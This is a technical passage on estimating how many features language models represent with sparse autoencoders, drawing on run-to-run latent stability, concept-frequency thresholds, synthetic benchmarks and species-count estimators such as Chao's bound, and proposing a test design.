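The curve was still rising after the nine runs on Pythia-160M. The researchers found that the share of latents unique to one run fell as a power law towards a constant above zero. If that constant is real, every further run will add about the same number of new latents, and the total will grow without limit. A finite list of features would eventually run out of new ones. Arbitrary cuts can keep producing new latents for much longer, because the number of directions that are all more than 46 degrees apart grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, nine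 runs are too few to distinguish a constant from a very slow decline.

Longer training doesn't seem to eliminate unstable latents. In the GPT-2 experiments, their share fell as training increased from 10 million tokens but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion.

As a control, the researchers in the same study also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and very few latents were stable. An accumulation curve for that model would rise steeply even though the model has learned nothing, so a rising curve isn't evidence of many learned features. They also pooled the latents from different runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. The latents that appear in only a few runs are therefore not needed for the usual quality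 of reconstruction, although some may still represent rare features.

Most of these studies also feed every run the same data in the same order, which makes the runs less independent. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M without a shared order. At a cosine of 0.9, about 20% of latents matched between runs that differed in both starting weights and data order, and 30% matched between two runs that differed only in data order. Runs that share an order probably overlap more than fully independent ones, which lowers the estimate.

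Even a flat curve would apply only to features that the training method can find. If a feature appears too rarely in the training data for any run to learn it, its q is zero. Like an animal that never enters a trap, it adds nothing to f1 or f2, however many dictionaries a researcher trains.

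## Checks against lists of known concepts and against synthetic data

One way to look for features that every training run misses is to list concepts the model clearly represents and check whether the dictionary has a latent for each.

Templeton and colleagues checked their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet against known concepts. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each of the five most active latents responds to. A human judge decided whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that referred to mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but one with "especially" in place of "such as" barely passed.

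Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the widest dictionary, with 34 million latents of which about 12 million were alive, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

A list of known concepts, such as the London boroughs, can serve as one of the two samples in a Lincoln–Petersen estimate. If the 12 million live latents cover 60% of all features, the same share as for the boroughs, the model has 20 million features. This estimate is probably far too low, because people write about London boroughs more often than about most concepts a model represents, and common concepts are the easiest to find with a dictionary.

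### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency using four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), each with 100 to 200 concepts. They chose single words with few other common meanings and counted them in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The counts include some false matches, such as the verb "lead" for the element.

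Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, and this threshold was similar in all four categories.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Slightly below one in 1.0 million |
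| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Slightly below one in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Slightly below one in 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues speculate that this rule is connected to Zipf's law. If a dictionary with N live latents covers the N most frequent features, and the frequency of the i-th most frequent feature is proportional to i^(−a), the threshold should fall as N^(−a). The widest dictionary has about 11 times as many live latents as the narrowest, so its threshold should be lower by a factor of about 11 if a = 1, 19 if a = 1.2 and 6 if a = 0.74. The curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided after rescaling by the number of live latents, which suggests that a is close to 1, at least for named things. This evidence doesn't depend on fitting a line to firing frequencies, but it is rough because some live latents repeat or split others.

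The rule also uses word frequency, which differs from how often latents fire. For example, a latent for a country can fire on a description that never names the country, and on text in other languages.

If the rule still holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the widest one has. If a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must also grow 83-fold. The trend that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4 would require only 18 times as much data. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so with 83 times as much data it would rise about 7,000-fold. For a layer with 4,096 numbers per token, a billion latents would need about 8 trillion weights.

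The rule helps predict which concepts a dictionary will miss. The number of missing concepts depends on how many are rarer than the threshold, and the study did not measure that.

### What a missing latent means

A model may represent a concept without having a separate feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. If a dictionary has no latent for a borough, it may therefore have missed a feature, or the model may represent the borough with a combination of features that the dictionary found.

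The procedure can also miss latents, because Templeton and colleagues describe one prompt per concept and a latent may not fire on that prompt. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rare latents in ordinary TopK dictionaries stayed active on a paraphrase of the original text only 69% of the time. If a borough's latent had an independent 69% chance of firing on each prompt, three differently worded prompts would find it 97% of the time. But the same latents were active on 45% of paraphrases of unrelated texts, so many of them were not very specific.

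A latent with a convincing explanation may also match nothing in the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on language models while keeping the latents' directions or activation patterns at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. So an explanation that names a borough is good evidence that the latent responds to the borough, but weaker evidence that the model has a feature for it.

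Wider dictionaries also offer more chances for accidental matches. In tests on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that even untrained dictionaries matched human labels better as their width grew from 128 to 4,096. Templeton and colleagues looked at only five latents per concept, which should limit this problem. In the image tests, the matching also failed for a rare concept, birds with purple underparts, as none of the four images retrieved for it showed such a bird.

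Rare concepts are hard to check because examples are scarce. In July 2024, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 text snippets for four concepts so they could measure how often a latent fires when its concept is present. They found too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to measure this. For the other three concepts, they found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic.

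### Olah's argument from San Francisco

In a note from the same month, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, considered how many features might lie below the threshold. He had in mind a dictionary of 13 million features, which included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about where its streets cross. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred shops, streets and parks like these, so the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, which would be at least 1.3 billion.

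Olah gave other reasons to expect many rare features. Claude could identify Olah, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for someone so little known. There might also be features for memorized passages, and these features could be very numerous and almost never active. Olah compared such rare features to dark matter, which astronomers know only from its effects, and thought that features below some frequency might be practically impossible to find without a breakthrough in training methods.

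The argument's weakest assumption is that everything the model has learned about has its own feature in the layer under study. Suppose a model has learned about 100 kinds of place in each of 10,000 districts. A separate feature for each combination would require a million features, but one for each kind and one for each district would require only 10,100. The model might also assemble information about a particular shop over several layers, without ever representing the shop as a single feature.

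The argument also treats San Francisco as typical, which matters less. Grammar and punctuation probably don't have a hundred undiscovered features for every known one. Even if only a tenth of the dictionary's latents had a hundred related undiscovered features each, though, the total would be about 11 times what the dictionary had found. The starting figure of 13 million may also be too high, because several latents can cover one concept.

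There are also reasons to think the total is higher. A hundred places per neighbourhood was a minimum, and the dictionary had latents for only some of the neighbourhoods. Memorized passages and features in other layers would add more.

Neither the size of the layer nor the amount of training text rules out a hundredfold increase in the number of features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed to read out each of m features linearly, with at most k active at once, grows no faster than k² log m. Going from 13 million features to 1.3 billion raises log m by 28%, so if k stays the same, about 28% more dimensions would be enough to keep the same guarantee. A shop that appears once in 1.3 billion tokens would appear about 7,700 times in ten trillion tokens of training text, which is probably often enough for a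 model to learn about it.

Olah's argument is therefore a good reason to think that the dictionary misses many things the model has learned. It is much weaker evidence for a hundredfold shortfall in features, because nobody has established how often a learned item has its own feature.

### What wider dictionaries add

Comparing dictionaries of different widths shows some of what the narrower ones miss. In the 1-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco. It split into two latents in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes that had no counterpart among the nearby latents in the narrowest dictionary.

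In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in a wider dictionary, they found the most similar decoder direction in a narrower one, and called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was at most 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of 0.35.

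They tested this distinction by adding latents from the wider dictionary to the narrower one, one at a time. About 96% of the novel latents reduced the reconstruction error, while 68% of the others increased it, because the narrower dictionary already contained most of what they represent. Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the error by almost 10%.

Bussmann and Leask then built a combined dictionary, going through the widths in order and adding only latents that differed from all those already in it. It had 1,425 latents after width 1,536, apparently 10,485 after width 12,288, and 40,214 after width 49,152. The fourfold increase in width from 12,288 to 49,152 thus gave 3.8 times as many distinct latents, with little sign of levelling off.

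Some of this growth may not come from new features. Two dictionaries of the same width trained with different seeds also have many latents that don't match at a cutoff of 0.7, and Bussmann and Leask did not include such a pair for comparison. Most novel latents reduce the error, but a latent can do this by representing a mixture of features.

Tests on common concepts show much smaller gains from width. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* compares dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 113 classification tasks, using the single best latent for each task. Increasing the width from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents improved accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points for two common types of dictionary, and by 1.8 points for a new type called BeFOND. The additional latents may represent concepts that none of the tasks involve, so this plateau doesn't mean that the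 model has few features left to find.

### Recovery of rare features in synthetic data

SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark of artificial activations, has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active in each sample. The features' firing frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve with an exponent of 0.5, from 40% of samples down to one in 2,000. About two thirds of the features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The feature directions are about as crowded as those of a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

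*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports tests on this benchmark with dictionaries of 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. The table gives F1 scores for how well latents detect their matching features. "Modified training" includes steps to keep latents from dying.

| Type of dictionary | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Live latents | F1, rarest quarter, modified training |
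|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each latent) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,292 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK (TopK applied across a batch) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 14,712 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.55 | 0.41 | 11,225 | 0.85 |
| Penalty on activity | 0.64 | 0.52 | 16,235 | Not tested |
| Matching Pursuit (picks latents one at a time) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 16,382 | Not tested |
| BeFOND (active latents compete in repeated steps) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 16,384 | Not tested |

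Even the rarest feature appeared about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the low scores. The number of live latents is also a poor measure of recovery. In the dictionary trained with a penalty on activity, that number is within 1% of the true number of features, but the dictionary detects the rarest quarter of features poorly. An estimator that counted JumpReLU's live latents perfectly would give about half the true number of features.

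These scores can improve quickly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* credits BeFOND's results partly to a learning rule that compensates for how seldom rare features are active. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an AI-led search that raised the average F1 on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.97, equal to the score of detectors trained directly on the true features. Some of the gain may be specific to this benchmark.

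Korznikov and colleagues tested much rarer features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The most frequent fired in about 6% of samples and the rarest in one in 316,000, with frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other types of dictionary recovered 7–9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

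In a third experiment, Plascencia (2026, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*) trained 200 dictionaries on synthetic features that tend to occur together. The dictionaries reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features. About ten times as many latents as features were active, so the latents' firing counts would be a poor measure of how often the features occurred.

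### Chao's estimate with a known total

The table shows the expected results of Chao's formula on the population that Korznikov and colleagues used, for two sets of counts. One set comes from the true features. The other comes from an idealized dictionary that has a perfect latent for each of the 1,376 most frequent features (43% of all features) and no other latents.

| Samples | True features seen | Chao's total, true features | Chao's total, idealized dictionary |
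|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,525 | 1,846 | 1,361 |
| 10,000 | 2,260 | 2,564 | 1,376 |
| 100,000 | 2,920 | 3,099 | 1,376 |
| 1 million | 3,197 | 3,200 | 1,376 |

The estimate computed from the true features starts too low and approaches 3,200 as the sample grows. When computed from the dictionary's features instead, it settles at 1,376 by 10,000 samples, missing the other 1,824.

A real dictionary could give a misleadingly good result. Korznikov and colleagues set their dictionary's width to 3,200, the true number of features, and the latents that failed to recover a feature would still fire on something. The estimate could therefore approach 3,200 simply because of the chosen width. A proper test has to vary the width and the number of features separately.

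### A test of the estimators

SynthSAEBench would need different settings for this purpose. In a sample of 100,000, even its rarest feature should appear about 50 times, so there would be nothing unseen to estimate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allow users to change the frequencies and the number of features. A test could proceed as follows:

1. Build synthetic models with 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 features. Generating 100 million samples takes about five minutes for the smallest and four hours for the largest.
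2. Give the features frequencies proportional to 1/(i + b)^a, with a between 1 and 2, and repeat the test with lognormal frequencies. Choose b so that about 34 features are active per sample and none is active in more than 40% of samples. With a = 2, b is about 84. The rarest feature then appears once in 94,000 samples in the smallest model and once in 380 million in the largest.
3. Apply the estimators to the true features in samples of 10,000 to 10 million, with 200 samples of each size. Compare Good–Turing with the true missing mass, Good–Toulmin with the number of new features in a doubled sample, and Chao's bound with the true total. This measures the errors of the estimators without those of a dictionary.
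4. Train dictionaries with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents on each synthetic model, using several seeds and at least two training methods. Apply the same estimators to the latents' firing counts, without telling the person doing the calculations how many features there are.
5. Compare dictionaries of the same width trained on models with different numbers of features. If the estimates follow the width and hardly change with the true total, they are no use for counting a model's features.
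6. Repeat the test with samples grouped into artificial documents, each of which makes a few topics more common. The standard benchmark draws every sample independently, so it can't show the errors that come from treating related tokens as separate draws.

The threshold rule could be tested on the same dictionaries by checking whether a feature whose frequency is about one over the number of live latents has a 50% chance of being recovered.

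Good results in such a test would apply only to models whose features resemble the synthetic ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, or which correlations and hierarchies, would be realistic for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that results from a synthetic study in which every feature was active in about 9% of samples are not evidence about how well dictionaries recover rare features of language. Testing with several frequency curves would at least show which conclusions depend on the shape of the tail.
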